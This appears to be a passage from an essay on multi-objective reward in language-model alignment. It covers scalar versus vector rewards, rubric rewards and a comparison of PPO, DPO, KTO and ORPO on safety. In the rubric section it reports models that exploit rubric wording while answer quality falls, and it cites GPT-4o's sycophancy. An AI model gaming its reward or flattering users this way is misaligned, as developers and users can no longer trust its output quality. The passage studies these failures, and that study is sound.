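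Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that scalar reward is the special case, because a method that handles any number of rewards can also handle one, but not the reverse. They also pointed out that a weighted sum of rewards can't reach every reasonable trade-off or express a strict priority of one reward over another.

Their more practical argument is that priorities change. An agent that has learned separately how its actions affect speed, safety and cost can adapt almost immediately when its users decide that safety matters more, whereas an agent that has seen only the total must learn again. Vamplew and colleagues consider such changes inevitable because people rarely specify what they want correctly on the first attempt. They propose a cycle in which the system learns policies for many possible trade-offs and follows the one that best fits current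 priorities, and an overseer then reviews the outcome. If something goes wrong, the separate values help the overseer work out whether the system misjudged the consequences or had the wrong priorities.

The two groups are partly answering different questions. Silver and colleagues ask whether reward can produce ability, and suggest that the choice of reward may hardly matter. An agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might learn to use tools, persuade people to help and build a pebble-collecting corporation. To Vamplew and colleagues, this resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a machine that consumes everything to make paperclips. Vamplew and colleagues have the stronger argument about faithfulness, because if almost any reward can produce a capable agent, the agent's capability is no evidence that its reward captured what anyone meant. Using several rewards isn't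 sufficient for safety either, because all of them could omit the same important thing, as OpenAI's tests did.

The separate claim that a scalar reward can express any goal is known as the reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) sets out the conditions under which it holds. As *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, these conditions exclude outcomes that nobody can compare or trade off, just as the conditions for a score do. The usual step-by-step reward also can't express a strict priority, except in trivial cases. However, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) provides an efficient way to check whether such a reward can express a particular task and, if so, to construct it. Developers therefore shouldn't assume either that a suitable scalar exists for the behaviour they want or that none does.

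### Training on several objectives

Most methods for training on several objectives still add them up, as *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) observes. Rewards that vary more can dominate the total, just as tests with more varied scores can dominate an average, so a method called GDPO first puts the rewards on a common scale. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) points out that updates for conflicting preferences also interfere with each other, and it combines policies instead of rewards. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes older alternatives, such as training on the objectives one after another or merging models trained for different goals.

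Some newer methods let the user choose the weights. *One Model for All* (2026) puts the user's weights at the start of the prompt, so one model can serve people with different priorities. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) builds a small portfolio of models to cover the possible weightings. These methods help with OpenAI's problem of having one default for everybody, if users know their own weights and the objectives include what they care about.

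Recording why people prefer an answer can also help. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) note that annotators weigh helpfulness, safety and clarity, but the reward model learns only which answer won. They gave ten reward models additional information about each answer's length, toxicity and similarity to the prompt, and whether it was a refusal. Performance rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, they tested how well the reward models predicted people's choices, and a reward model that predicts well may still be easy to exploit, particularly through length, which is one of the easiest things for a model to change.

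Rubrics can supply the reward too, with an LLM judge checking the criteria one by one. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers have used them to train models for medicine, science, instruction following and agentic work. This is progress, because it extends reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks where no program can check the answer. But the points usually add up to one total, and models learn to exploit it. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes models that satisfy a rubric's literal wording while the overall quality of their answers falls. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that rubric rewards produce the same rise and decline that Gao and colleagues measured, at least on tasks unlike those in training.

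The judge can be at fault as well as the rubric. *MetaRubric* (2026) tested this by deleting content from responses, and found that a response could keep its points for a criterion after losing the passage that had earned them. Removing these undeserved points can reverse an update, so that training discourages a response it would otherwise have encouraged.

Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out random criteria at each training step, so the rubric varies from step to step, and *RubricArmor* repairs the rubric before training starts. Because each criterion is written down, a developer can at least find and correct a faulty one, which is much harder with a reward model that outputs only a number.

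Even when developers use the same data, the training method affects which qualities improve. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared four common methods:

- PPO uses reinforcement learning against a reward model.
- DPO learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.
- KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each answer.
- ORPO learns from pairs while also imitating the preferred answers.

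All four started from the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and learned from the same mixture of general and safety data. The researchers scored the results on factuality, safety, conciseness, diversity and proactivity, which here means suggesting an acceptable alternative when refusing a harmful request.

No method was best at everything. DPO and KTO were the most factually robust on unfamiliar prompts, while PPO and DPO were the safest. DPO was also the most reliably proactive on unfamiliar requests, but its answers tended to be long. PPO best balanced proactivity with conciseness.

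The safety results also illustrate the danger of selecting on a familiar test. These are the percentages of harmful requests that each model wrongly answered, with little randomness in the responses:

| Method | Requests like those in training | BeaverTails (unfamiliar) | DataAdvisor (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.9 | 12.6 | 2.6 |
| KTO | 4.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |
| PPO | 6.1 | 18.0 | 0.4 |
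| ORPO | 7.4 | 39.0 | 50.1 |

On familiar requests, PPO and ORPO look almost equally safe, and KTO looks safer than either. But on DataAdvisor, ORPO answered half the harmful requests and PPO almost none. All four models wrongly refused at most 2.2% of harmless requests in these conditions, so the safer models weren't just refusing everything.

Janiak and colleagues used small, old models, so the ranking of methods may not apply to current ones. The conciseness results are also less reliable than the safety results, because the LLM judge agreed with human annotators only 63.2% of the time on conciseness, compared with 98.4% on safety.

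### Every update needs a direction

A defender of single scores could object that training needs a scalar regardless of what evaluators publish. Each update moves the model's parameters in one direction, and any rule for choosing that direction balances the objectives in some way. This is largely true even of methods that don't add up rewards. GAPO, for example, calculates a separate direction for each objective but then combines them into one update.

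But a developer doesn't always need an exchange rate between objectives to improve a model. In the invented example, model C started at 70% on both measures. One round of training on requirements and two on limits would bring it to 80% and 74%, which is better on both. The developer needs an exchange rate only to choose between improvements, or once every available change makes something worse. It is then better to state the weights than to let the training method determine them.

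A developer also doesn't have to use the same scalar to train a model and to decide whether to release it. The developer can change the weights on the reward's signals during training, and can keep some tests out of the reward altogether. A sycophancy test that wasn't part of GPT-4o's reward could have revealed the problem before launch, regardless of how OpenAI combined its training signals.

Even a separate test becomes less reliable if the developer keeps producing new versions until one passes, because repeated selection is a form of optimization. New human judgements help counter this. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k stages, with new human labels and a new reward model at each stage, raises the final true score by β × d × log k. The new labels correct mistakes that the model has learned to exploit, but they can't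 show what users meant if the labelers don't know.
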